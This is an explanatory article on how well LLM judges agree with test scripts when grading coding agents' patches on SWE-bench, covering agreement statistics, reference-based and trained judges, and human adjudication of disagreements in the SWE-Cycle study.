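# LLM judges and test scripts as graders of coding agents: how often they agree, and which is right when they do not

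## Two ways to grade a coding agent's patch

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project, then returns a patch, which is a text file listing the lines to add and remove. Its usual job is to resolve an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request filed with the project. Having people check whether each patch does this is slow and costly, so researchers mostly rely on two automatic graders. A *test script* applies the patch, runs a fixed set of tests and returns pass or fail. A *judge* is another language model that reads the issue and the patch and judges whether the patch resolves the issue. The two graders often disagree, and studies of these disagreements reach conflicting conclusions about which grader was right.

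### From an issue to pass or fail

Most test scripts in this research follow the design of *SWE-bench* (2023), by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues. They collected pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Further filtering left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the fix that the maintainers merged (the *gold patch*) or the tests that came with it.

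In one of the tasks, sphinx-8713, a user had reported that an extension for Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when the setting `napoleon_use_param` is on. SWE-Llama, an early model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for the benchmark, edited the correct function. But its patch made the function behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the gold patch checks the setting first.

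To grade such a patch, the script resets the repository to its state before the fix, activates an environment with the right dependencies, installs the project and adds the maintainers' tests. Then it applies the patch. If the patch fails to apply, the script tries to repair its line numbers and surrounding context and applies it again. If it fails again, it scores zero. Once the patch applies, the script runs the test files that the maintainers' pull request changed and saves the log.

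Projects print their test results in different formats, so a project-specific parser turns the text log into a list of test names, each marked as a pass or a fail. The script checks this list against two others, which Jimenez and colleagues had made by running the same tests before and after applying the gold patch. *Fail-to-pass tests* failed before the gold patch and passed after it, so they check whether the issue is fixed. *Pass-to-pass tests* passed both times, so they check that what already worked still works. The agent's patch passes only if every test on both lists appears in the log as passed. A test missing from the log for any reason counts as failed. In the Sphinx case, one test compares the documentation produced with the setting off against the expected text, and SWE-Llama's patch fails it. An agent's *resolve rate* is the share of issues for which its patch passes the script.

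The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so whether a patch counts as fixing the issue often depends on a single test. That test may also be *overspecified*, meaning that it requires something the issue never states, such as a function name or the exact wording of an error message. Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove the worst cases by dropping tasks whose tests call functions or classes that only the gold patch introduces, but tests that require an exact message or output format can remain.

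Much of the evidence on judges comes from two later benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks. Three annotators assessed whether each task had a clear issue, appropriate tests and a solvable problem (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). They estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. SWE-bench Pro has 731 longer tasks and also grades patches by running tests (*SWEPatchTest*, 2026). The Pro tasks are harder. In the filtered subsets that Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) used in *SWE-Cycle*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks for its code on 53.3% of the Verified tasks and 28.1% of the Pro tasks.

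### A judge on the same patch

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LLM judges, defines a judge by its inputs and outputs. The judge takes a type of evaluation (scoring one item or comparing several), a set of criteria, the item to be graded and sometimes a reference solution. It returns a result, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. For a coding agent, the item is the patch, the criterion is some wording of "does this resolve the issue?", and the natural reference is the gold patch.

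*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) prints the full prompt of a *patch-only judge*, which has no reference and runs no code. The model receives the repository name, the issue and the patch. It returns a rationale of two to five sentences, a verdict of RESOLVED or NOT_RESOLVED, and a probability that the patch resolves the issue. When Li's program could not parse a verdict, it asked the model once more and counted a second unreadable answer as a rejection.

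If this judge received the Sphinx patch, it would see an edit to the right function that fixes the reported symptom. To reject the patch, it would have to infer that the setting can also be off and that the function must then behave differently. A careful reader could infer this, because the issue names the setting. But the judge sees only the changed lines and a little code around them, and nothing in its input shows the correct output when the setting is off.

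The omission is much easier to spot with the gold patch alongside, because the gold patch contains the missing check. Guan and colleagues ran one judge on the same submissions with and without the gold patch. For code fixes, its rate of accepting submissions the script had failed was 8.7% with the gold patch and 14.3% without it. The scores diverged most on partly correct submissions, where a judge without a reference would be expected to miss what is absent. The rate of rejecting submissions the script had passed was 0.3% with the gold patch and 0.2% without it, so the judge rarely, if ever, penalized patches just for looking different from the reference.

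A judge that sees the tests can work out, without running them, whether the patch would pass, which can bring its verdicts closer to the script's. In the Sphinx task, it would see the output the tests expect when the setting is off. Depending on its instructions, a judge can also use the tests to overrule the script. To check disputed verdicts, Li used a separate model and a separate prompt containing the gold patch, the maintainers' test changes and the names of the tests that must pass. Li instructed this model to answer CORRECT if the patch fixes the issue as described and would fail only because the tests are overspecified.

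A *code-running judge* works as an agent in the repository, where it can run tests, builds and scripts of its own. It can run the Sphinx patch with the setting off rather than guess what happens. It can also read the raw log, so it doesn't have to rely on a parser that may be faulty. But it is not fully independent of the tests. SWE-Cycle's rubric for its judge gives a code fix zero out of two for execution if any fail-to-pass test fails, so some of the agreement between that judge and a script is built in.

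### Counting agreement

Each patch ends up with two verdicts, and the pairs fill a two-by-two table. The numbers below are invented, for 100 patches.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests pass** | 50 | 10 (rejected passes) | 60 |
| **Tests fail** | 16 (accepted failures) | 24 | 40 |
| **Total** | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The judge and the tests disagree on 26 patches. The judge accepts 16 that fail the tests (*accepted failures*) and rejects 10 that pass them (*rejected passes*). *Raw agreement* is the share of patches in the other two cells, which is (50 + 24) / 100, or 74%.

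That sounds better than it is. A judge that accepted every patch without reading it would agree with the script on 60 of these 100, simply because 60 pass. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what two unrelated graders would reach with the same overall acceptance rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.74, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The tests pass 60% of patches and the judge accepts 66%, so $p_e = 0.60 \times 0.66 + 0.40 \times 0.34 = 0.532$. Kappa is 0.208 / 0.468, or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that accepts every patch gets 0.

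The correction can matter a good deal in practice. Li put the same patches to the same judges a second time, to see how stable their verdicts were. GPT-5 mini repeated its first verdict in 88.5% of cases and GPT-6 Sol in 90.5%, a gap of two points, but the kappas were 0.69 and 0.80. (The figures also mean that a judge disagrees with *itself* on roughly one patch in ten, so some of its disagreements with a script are noise.)

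Kappa still combines both kinds of disagreement. Separating them requires a reference, meaning whatever counts as the true answer for the calculation. A grader's *false acceptance rate* is the share of patches wrong by the reference that it accepts, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of patches correct by the reference that it rejects. With the tests as reference, the judge in the table has a false acceptance rate of 40% (16/40) and a false rejection rate of about 17% (10/60).

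Neither rate means much alone, because a grader can reduce either one to zero by accepting every patch or rejecting every patch. Test suites also trade one kind of error for the other. *SWEPatchTest* examined suites written by language models, and the configuration that caught the most wrong patches (88.57%) accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

### Why agreement does not show who is right

The table doesn't show which grader made the mistakes. If both graders were right wherever they agreed, and the judge was also right about all 26 disagreements, the judge scored 100% and the script 74%. If the script was right about all 26 instead, the scores swap. The table and kappa are the same in both cases. Both graders are proxies for whether the patch does what the issue asks. The only way to learn which grader was right is to review the disputed patches again, which is called *adjudication*.

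Suppose adjudicators review the 26 disputed patches, including the 16 that failed the tests but were accepted by the judge. They find that 12 of those 16 were correct, and they side with the tests on the other 14 disputed patches. Now 72 patches are correct and 28 are wrong. The judge's false acceptance rate drops from 40% to 4/28, about 14%, although its verdicts have not changed. The test script had no errors by definition while it was the reference, but it now has a false rejection rate of 12/72, about 17%. Adjudicators who review only the disputed patches will miss any that both graders got wrong.

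A test script can be a misleading reference. On a task from the web framework Django, for example, the script failed a patch that Guan and colleagues consider correct. Their judge gave the patch full marks when it had the gold patch for comparison, but one mark out of four when it did not, because the agent had left unresolved merge conflict markers in a test file. Their error table uses the script as its reference, so by its definitions the full marks are a false acceptance. Li treats test outcomes as "reference standards, not ground truth" because other researchers have found that SWE-bench's tests accept some incorrect patches and reject some correct ones.

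### Correct by which standard

Even a perfect adjudicator needs to know which of three things "the patch resolves the issue" means. It can mean that the patch fixes what the issue describes, or that it does what the maintainers intended, including things they knew but the issue does not mention. Or it can mean that the patch is fit to merge, which also depends on readability, scope, and whether anyone wants the change.

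The two ways of grading can give different verdicts on real tasks. Brand and Denain describe an issue in SWE-bench Verified that reports a failure with negative hours, while the tests also cover negative minutes. A patch that repairs only the hours fixes everything in the report but fails the tests. Applying a deliberately strict reading, they counted the task as faulty, but one could equally argue that any competent engineer would have fixed the minutes too. An LLM judge could accept this patch and a test script could fail it without any disagreement about what the code does.

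Judge prompts tend to blur the distinction. Li's patch-only prompt defines a resolved issue as one where the problem is fixed "in the way the maintainers would expect", the relevant tests would pass and existing functionality keeps working. The model therefore has to assess the issue, guess the maintainers' intent and predict the test result in one verdict. The separate prompt for disputed cases gives priority to the issue and makes allowances for overspecified tests. A patch could therefore fail under the first prompt and pass under the second, with both verdicts correct.

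Whether a patch is fit to merge is even further from what tests measure. They do not cover readability or efficiency, and Jimenez and colleagues themselves warned that code from language models is often worse than human code on both. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of how willing reviewers were to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed a project's automated checks. For every type of change, more respondents rated AI-written code below human-written code than above it. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 rated it lower and 21 rated it higher. These are stated attitudes rather than decisions on actual patches, but *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at real projects and found that many of the maintainers' objections were subjective, for instance that a change was pointless.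 Test scripts do not check for that, but a judge might if its rubric covers such concerns. The judge in SWE-Cycle, for example, withholds top marks for static review when a patch changes more than it needs to.

Graders can disagree often when they apply different standards. In a second experiment, Li had judges grade conversations between customers and AI service agents. The benchmark's own reward checks only the final state of a database, whereas Li's prompt also asked whether the agent had followed the written policy. GPT-6 Sol, as judge, rejected 350 conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the reward counts as successes. In 31.7% of those rejections, its rationale cited a rule that the reward does not check, which forbids calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Li thinks the judge may have been right about the policy, but its verdicts were wrong as predictions of the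 reward.

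## How often judges that run no code match the test result

The experiments in this section all treat the test result as correct, so a verdict that contradicts the tests counts as the judge's error even when the tests are wrong.

### With only the issue and the patch

Li collected 35 public entries from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, all made with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a language model work through a command line. On the 250 issues in Li's sample, the weakest entry had a resolve rate of 20.0% and the strongest 77.6%. Li gave the patches to three patch-only judges and got answers from all three on 8,743 of them. (A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, so Li left it out of the main analysis.)

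| Judge | Median false acceptance rate | Range across agents | Median false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

For the median agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about two thirds of the patches that failed the tests. GPT-6 Sol accepted fewer of them, but it also rejected more of the patches that passed. If half the patches passed and half failed, these medians imply that GPT-6 Sol would still match the tests most often, about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 60% for GPT-5 mini and 50% for a coin flip.

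The ranges are very wide, partly because of empty patches. Agents submitted 271 of these, which all failed the tests and which every judge rejected, so an agent with many of them looks easy to judge. False acceptance tends to be higher for stronger agents, whose rates are also based on fewer failing patches. The strongest agent had only 56 out of 250.

Suppose an agent has a resolve rate of 60% and GPT-6 Sol judges its patches with exactly the median error rates. Out of 100 patches, the judge accepts 16 of the 40 that fail the tests and rejects 13 of the 60 that pass. It agrees with the tests on the other 71, for a kappa of about 0.38. The same calculation gives 68% agreement for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 66% for GPT-5 mini, while accepting every patch unread would give 60%. Li took each median separately across the agents, so perhaps no actual agent has both error rates. But the example does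 show how a judge's total can mislead. This judge accepts 63 of the 100 patches, so its estimate of the resolve rate is only three points off, even though 29 of its verdicts contradict the tests.

Some of those 29 would be noise, because the judges do not always repeat their own verdicts (the kappas between Li's two runs were 0.69 to 0.80). Whenever a judge's two runs give different verdicts on a patch, one of them must contradict the test result. GPT-6 Sol changed its verdict on 9.5% of patches, so even if it matched the tests on all the others, its average agreement could not exceed about 95%. The limit is about 94% for GPT-5 mini and 96% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which repeated 92.4% of its verdicts. These limits are far above 71%, so most of the disagreement would recur if the judge graded the same patches again.

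False acceptance was also high when the patches came from OpenHands, another agent program, instead of mini-SWE-agent. In a follow-up, Li gave the same judges 1,981 patches from eight configurations of OpenHands. False acceptance ranged from 23.0% to 81.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 33.6% to 78.8% for GPT-5 mini and from 9.4% to 57.6% for GPT-6 Sol. The patches were for the same 250 issues, so if the tests for those issues are unusual, both sets of results are affected.

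The judges accepted failing patches much more often on issues that few other agents had solved. Depending on the judge, the fitted false acceptance rate is 38 to 48 percentage points higher on an issue that no other agent solved than on one that all of them solved. Mistakes may be harder to spot on hard issues. Another possible explanation is that some issues went unsolved because their tests reject correct patches, in which case the judges were right to accept those patches. The association can't distinguish between the two explanations, but a blinded second model that checked a sample of the accepted failures mostly agreed with the test results.

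### Adding the agent's own account, or the tests

Li found no clear evidence that patch-only judges accept more bad patches when they also see the message in which the agent explains what it did. The test covered 2,100 patches from 21 of the agents, with three prompts for each patch: the patch alone, the patch with the agent's own final message, and the patch with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. Adding the agent's own message changed the false acceptance rate by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three intervals include zero, and the highest upper limit is an average increase of about 3.5 points. The messages did not help the judges recognise good patches either.

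Showing the judge the maintainers' tests is more promising, since they determine the result that the judge has to match. Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues tried this with Claude 3 Opus in *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (January 2025). They showed the model one agent's patches for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, pairing each patch with one of the new tests at a time. The model predicted whether that test would pass, and a patch counted as a predicted success if the model predicted a pass for every test. The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that were predicted, was 82.1%. This was 38.9% higher, in relative terms, than the best of the other LLM judges they tried, which included judges that compared the patch with the gold patch and judges that predicted the outcome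 of all the tests at once.

Yadavally and colleagues say in their abstract that they can predict the build status (whether all the tests pass) in 84.8% of instances, but in their results that figure is the accuracy on individual tests. About 85% of those tests passed, so a model that answered "pass" every time would have done just as well. Claude 3 Opus came close to doing that. It correctly predicted 98.8% of the passes but caught only 10.3% of the failures, even after the researchers added a rule that turned its least confident predictions on long tests into failures. A judge that misses so many failures is of little use for finding bad patches, even if its overall accuracy is high.

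### Adding the gold patch and the repository

More recent models do much better, at least when they also have the gold patch. Ugare and Chandra (*Agentic Code Reasoning*, 2026) asked Claude models whether an agent's patch and the gold patch would get the same test results. The gold patch passes the tests, so a "yes" predicts that the agent's patch passes too. They used 200 patches that an agent running Gemini 3 Pro had written for SWE-bench Verified, half of which passed. They varied how much the judge could see and how it had to reason.

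| What the judge had | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call with the issue and the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Free exploration of the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploration with a structured written argument | 91.5% | 93.0% |

The exploring judges could search the repository and read the maintainers' tests there. They could also run small scripts of their own to check how Python behaves, but they could not run the project's code or its tests.

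Even the single call does far better than Li's judges would on an equal mix, and much of the difference probably comes from the gold patch. A program that measured only how similar the text of the two patches was got 73%, although that figure is inflated because Ugare and Chandra chose its threshold on the same 200 patches. Guan and colleagues also found that the same judge made fewer false acceptances when it had the gold patch. But the gold patch can't be credited with the whole gap, because the judge models, the agents and the question put to the judge also differ between Li's study and Ugare and Chandra's.

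The first three rows of the table differ little. One percentage point is two of the 200 patches, so Opus 4.5 judged a net three more patches correctly when given the full files, and a net two more when allowed to explore freely instead. With the structured argument, Opus 4.5 judged 12 more patches correctly than with free exploration and Sonnet 4.5 judged 14 more, but both took roughly twice as many steps.

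Ugare and Chandra call this method semi-formal reasoning. The judge fills in a template, stating what each patch changes and then tracing the code to predict whether the patch passes each test and why. If the judge concludes that the patches differ, it must name a test that separates them. Otherwise, it must argue that no such test exists.

A Django example (django-13670) shows what the template is for. Two patches were meant to fix how Django prints a two-digit year for years before 1000. One took the year modulo 100. The other called `format(self.data.year, "04d")` and kept the last two characters. Reasoning without the template, the judge concluded that the patches were equivalent, because the second would turn the year 476 into "0476" and then "76", the same result as the first. That would be correct for Python's built-in `format`, but the file defines its own `format` function, which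 takes a date, so the second patch crashes when it passes a number. When the judge used the template, it looked up the definition and found the problem. A judge that sees only the patches can't look up the definition, whereas a test script catches the error without doing so because the crash makes the test fail.

Judges still make many mistakes on harder cases. Ugare and Chandra also assembled 170 pairs of agent patches for the same issue, deliberately including patches that looked alike but got different test results. The template raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on these pairs from 78.2% to 88.8%. Most of the gain came on pairs with the same result, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. On pairs with different results, it rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%, so the judge still called about one in six of them equivalent. When one of the patches is the gold patch, this mistake is a false acceptance.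 In the experiment with the 200 patches, the remaining errors occurred because the judge stopped tracing too early, guessed what a library function does from its name, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it as irrelevant.

These judges also had an easier job in that they had to predict the test results, including those of any overspecified tests, and did not have to decide whether the patch resolves the issue. Reading an overspecified test raises a judge's agreement with the script but does not make it better at recognising correct patches. The method also needs tests to read, and Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that this limits where it can be used.

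### Training a judge on test results

The judges described so far are general-purpose models given a prompt. Developers can also train a model to judge, using patches whose test results are known. Those who build coding agents have a strong reason to do this because training an agent takes huge numbers of graded attempts, and running tests requires a working software environment for every project.

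These judges usually return a score between 0 and 1, so researchers measure them by *AUC* (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a judge that scores every passing patch above every failing one has an AUC of 1.

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to judge patches using the gold patch but not the maintainers' test code. The model first reads the issue and the gold patch and writes two to four questions, for example about where in the repository the fix should take effect or what else it might break. For each question, a separate copy of the model searches the repository with read-only commands and reports what it found. The model then reads the answers and both patches and gives its verdict. To produce training examples,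 a larger model followed the same steps on patches with known test results, and Zeng and colleagues kept only the attempts whose verdict matched the tests.

On 500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues, half of them successful, this judge reached an AUC of 0.810. The best general-purpose model tested, GPT-5.4, reached 0.759 without training for the task, and three others scored between 0.694 and 0.732. On 276 attempts from a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the trained judge fell to 0.721 and GPT-5.4 to 0.595, which is not far above chance. Most of the other evidence in this section comes from Python projects, and this result suggests it may not carry over to other languages.

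Searching the repository accounts for about half of the judge's lead over GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified. When Zeng and colleagues removed the questions, and the searches with them, the AUC fell from 0.810 with four questions to 0.783. Six or eight questions gave slightly worse results than four.

In the case that Zeng and colleagues describe in detail, the new judge's score matched the test result and an earlier judge's did not. An agent had fixed the colour of a label in the plotting library Matplotlib with an inline condition, whereas the maintainers had introduced a helper variable. The patch passed the tests. The DeepSWE verifier, an earlier trained judge, scored it at 0.035. The new judge checked that the fix covered both the horizontal and vertical axes, and scored it at 0.996.

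With an AUC of 0.81, the judge still ranks nearly one in five passing–failing pairs in the wrong order. This may matter little for training. An agent trained with the judge's scores as its reward resolved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, against 62.4% for one trained with real test results. Errors can average out over thousands of training attempts, but not in a decision about a single patch.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, trained a judge that reads the agent's whole *trajectory*, the record of everything the agent did, with each command and its output. The judge runs nothing itself, but it can read the results of any tests the agent ran. It is a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on trajectories labelled by the fail-to-pass tests. They evaluated it on 32 attempts by each of three agents at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, and the AUC was between 0.748 and 0.783.

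Its scores are well *calibrated*, meaning they can be read as probabilities. Roughly 80% of the attempts it scores at about 0.8 should pass. On average, its scores differed from the actual pass rates by 5 to 8 percentage points. Users therefore have some idea of when not to trust this judge, even though its ranking is far from perfect.

A judge picks worse attempts when long trajectories are cut off to fit its input limit. Only 12.5% of the trajectories fitted within 32,000 tokens (word fragments), but all of them fitted within 256,000. When the judge picked one of 32 attempts for each issue, the resolve rate of its picks rose from 67.4% with the smaller limit to 74.4% with the larger one.

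### Choosing between patches for the same issue

Some issues are much easier than others, so when AUC is calculated over patches from many issues, a judge can do well by recognising the easy issues and giving high scores to any patch for them. Asking the judge to choose between several attempts at the *same* issue removes this shortcut.

Shum and colleagues' judge did well on this test. By picking from 32 attempts, it raised the resolve rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% on a single attempt to 62.0%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. But judges that are about equally good at picking can differ in how well they separate passes from failures, as measured by AUC. Two early versions of the judge improved the resolve rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs were 0.764 and 0.669. When Shum and colleagues used the two as rewards for training an agent, training worked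 with the first and collapsed with the second.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, ran a selection test that involved no training. For each SWE-bench Verified issue they had three attempts, one each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The judge, an older model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared two trajectories at a time and rated each on a 20-level scale. Kwok and colleagues averaged over all 20 levels, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, rather than taking the most likely rating. They then averaged the results over eight repetitions and three criteria.

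The judge picked one of three attempts at each of 500 issues, and its picks resolved 78.2% of the issues. Picking at random would resolve 76.1%, and a perfect judge would resolve 84.4%, because all three attempts failed on the rest. The judge therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over random picking. Always taking the patch by Claude Opus 4.5 would resolve 76.8%, seven fewer issues than the judge's picks.

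This is less bad than it sounds, because a judge can only make a difference on issues where some attempts pass and others fail. The published rates imply that there were between 62 and 124 such issues among the 500. Still, these are the issues where a judge is most needed, and this one missed most of the possible improvement.

Kwok and colleagues examined the scoring method on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. A conventional judge, which gives a single whole-number rating, rated the successful and failed attempts equally in 26.7% of comparisons. The averaged ratings produced no ties and ranked the successful attempt higher in 74.7% of comparisons. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised this only to 77.5%. The small gain fits with Li's repeated runs. Averaging removes the noise in a judge's verdicts, but most errors remain because the judge makes them every time.

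### The results side by side

| Judge | Inputs | Data | Share that pass | Result against the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three patch-only judges (Li) | Issue, patch | 8,743 patches by 35 agents | 20.0–77.6%, by agent | Median false acceptance 40.0–66.0%, median false rejection 9.6–22.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus (Yadavally and colleagues) | Patch, one test at a time | One agent's patches, SWE-bench Lite | About 85% of tests | 84.8% accuracy per test |
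| Opus 4.5, one call (Ugare and Chandra) | Issue, patch, gold patch | 200 patches by one agent | 50% | 86.0% accuracy |
| Opus 4.5, structured argument (Ugare and Chandra) | The same, plus the repository with its tests | The same 200 patches | 50% | 93.0% accuracy |
| Trained 9B judge (Zeng and colleagues) | Issue, patch, gold patch, repository | 500 attempts | 50% | AUC 0.810 |
| Trained 30B judge (Shum and colleagues) | Full trajectory | 16,000 attempts by each of three agents | About 37–67%, by agent | AUC 0.748–0.783 |
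| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kwok and colleagues) | Pairs of trajectories | Three attempts at each of 500 issues | 76.1% | Picks resolve 78.2%, with a ceiling of 84.4% |

All the data come from SWE-bench Verified, except in the Claude 3 Opus row. Judges probably get better as they see more, but the last column can't establish this, because accuracy also depends on the share of patches that pass. A judge that accepted everything would score 50% on Ugare and Chandra's patches and about 85% on the tests that Yadavally and colleagues used. An AUC also can't be compared with an accuracy, because a judge with a high AUC can still make many errors if its threshold is in the wrong place.

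The choice of patches matters about as much as the choice of judge. In Li's experiment, GPT-6 Sol's false acceptance rate ranged from 2% to 69%, depending only on whose patches it was reading. Results differed similarly between the two studies of trained judges, which both tested an older model, the SWE-Gym verifier, on SWE-bench Verified. Shum and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.718 to 0.776, while Zeng and colleagues measured 0.610. That gap is larger than the one between most of the competing judges in either study.

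The table also leaves out what a judge may remember from training. SWE-bench's issues and gold patches are public, and Li points out, as do Ugare and Chandra, that the models may have seen them. A "patch-only" judge may therefore also be relying on its memory of the maintainers' fix. Its agreement with the tests could well be lower on a private codebase, where it would have no fix to remember.

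## Human reviewers settle 371 disagreements

In their SWE-Cycle study (May 2026), Guan and colleagues had people review 371 cases in which a code-running judge and a test script disagreed, and decide which was right. The reviewers sided with the judge in 98.6% of the cases and with the script in 0.5%. But only a quarter of the cases concerned code patches, many of the disagreements were probably about partial credit, and the reviewers could see the judge's reasoning when they decided.

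### The tasks

Guan and colleagues started with 1,531 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. They removed 128 tasks for which DeepSeek-V3.2 could write the correct patch without seeing the issue, presumably because it had memorised the fix. They then dropped tasks whose fixes had taken the maintainers less than a day or had drawn no review comments, which left 523. Finally, they ran the maintainers' tests before and after applying the gold patch and removed 34 tasks whose tests did not give the expected results. This last filter catches broken tests but not overspecified ones, because the gold patch passes those too. Of the 489 remaining tasks, 225 come from Verified, 203 from Pro and 61 from the multilingual set.

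The benchmark divides the work on an issue into three parts. In environment setup, the agent gets only the source code and must install what the project needs to run. In the code task, which is the ordinary SWE-bench task, it gets a working environment and an issue, and writes a fix. In test writing, it gets the issue and the fixed code, and writes tests that would have caught the bug. Agents attempt each part separately and then, in an end-to-end task, do all three in one session.

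Six models attempted every task: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.5. They all used the OpenCode agent program and had 90 minutes for each separate task and three hours for the end-to-end task.

### The judge

The judge is Claude Opus 4.5, working as an agent in the container where the coding agent did its work. Guan and colleagues call it SWE-Judge, a name it shares with an unrelated metric from 2025. The judge gives each submission a static score for what it finds by reading and a dynamic score for what happens when the work runs. Each score is 0, 1 or 2, and a submission counts as solved only if both scores are 2.

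| Task | Static score of 2 | Dynamic score of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment setup | All dependencies installed, with a clear and reproducible setup script | The environment activates, all fail-to-pass tests pass, and no pass-to-pass test newly fails |
| Code | A complete fix of the root cause, without unnecessary changes | All fail-to-pass tests pass, and no pass-to-pass test newly fails |
| Test writing | Meaningful assertions that cover the main scenarios, much as the maintainers' tests do | The new tests fail on the buggy code because of the bug, and pass on the fixed code |

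To grade a code patch, the judge first uses the issue and the gold patch to work out the root cause, the expected behaviour and the important edge cases. It checks the submission against these points, then runs the tests and reads the raw log. The median evaluation takes three to four minutes.

The dynamic rubric limits how far this judge can depart from the tests. A patch that fails any fail-to-pass test gets 0 for execution and at most half marks overall. If the judge follows the rubric, it can't give full marks to a correct patch that fails an overspecified test. It can overrule the script when a parser misreads the log or the test program crashes, but then it is correcting the script's report of the test results, not the tests themselves. The static score does let the judge mark down a patch that passes every test.

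In the end-to-end task, the judge can also write its own tests. One issue in NodeBB, a forum program, called for deleting image files from the disk when users remove their profile pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a fix that deletes the current file, whereas the gold patch deletes all the files that have accumulated for that user. The agent's own tests did not cover account deletion, so the judge wrote a test that creates dummy images, deletes the account and counts the remaining files. The judge found three and gave the code two marks out of four.

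The judge wrote its own scripts in 34.6% of the end-to-end evaluations and ran tests in 45.7%. Even if no evaluation included both, about a fifth included neither. Some of those submissions may have had environments too broken to run anything, and in others the judge may have relied on checking that the code compiled.

### The judge without the gold patch, and with another model

Guan and colleagues ran the judge twice on 8,678 submissions, once with the gold patch and once without it. Without the gold patch, average scores rose by 4.4 points on the separate code task (from 64.0% to 68.4%) and by 18.4 points on the code part of the end-to-end task (from 64.3% to 82.7%). Scores for test writing rose by 2.3 points in the separate task and 5.3 in the end-to-end one, while scores for environment setup hardly changed (−0.7 points). Nearly all of the increase was in the static scores. The dynamic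 scores stayed the same, as expected, because showing the judge the gold patch does not change whether a test passes.

They think the higher scores are inflated because a judge without the gold patch overlooks what a submitted patch leaves out. This fits the NodeBB case, where the leftover files would be easy to miss without knowing that the maintainers had dealt with them. Alternatively, the judge with the gold patch may be too harsh and mark down correct patches because they solve the problem differently.

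To rule this out, they note that submissions given full marks by the judge with the gold patch did not score higher when it graded them again without the gold patch. But those scores were already at the maximum, so they could not have risen. A correct patch that the judge had marked down unfairly would be among the submissions with part marks, where scores did rise without the gold patch, by as much as 13.6 points for those that had three marks out of four.

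Better evidence is that the judge with the gold patch rejected only 0.3% of the submissions that the script had passed. But this figure leaves out correct submissions that the script rejected because a test was overspecified.

Replacing the judge model made little difference to the totals. Guan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 grade the same outputs for 414 instances.

| Task | Solved, according to Opus 4.5 | Solved, according to GPT-5.4 |
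|---|---|---|
| Code | 41.9% | 40.3% |
| Test writing | 39.9% | 37.2% |
| Environment setup | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| End-to-end | 6.3% | 4.2% |

Opus 4.5 gave slightly higher scores than GPT-5.4 on every task, but both judges ranked the six coding models in the same order. Opus 4.5 also did not seem to favour Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Claude model. On the code task, for instance, it scored Sonnet's work 0.001 lower than GPT-5.4 did (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the other models' work 0.006 higher on average.

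These results support the leaderboard more than they support single verdicts. Two judges can each accept about 40% of patches and still accept rather different ones, and the published comparison does not include how often the two gave the same submission the same score. The human reviewers assessed only Opus 4.5's verdicts.

### How the reviewers reached a verdict

For each disagreement, the reviewers received the issue, the agent's submission and the gold patch. They also received the judge's scores and reasoning, the script's pass or fail verdict and execution logs, and a language model's analysis highlighting possible discrepancies.

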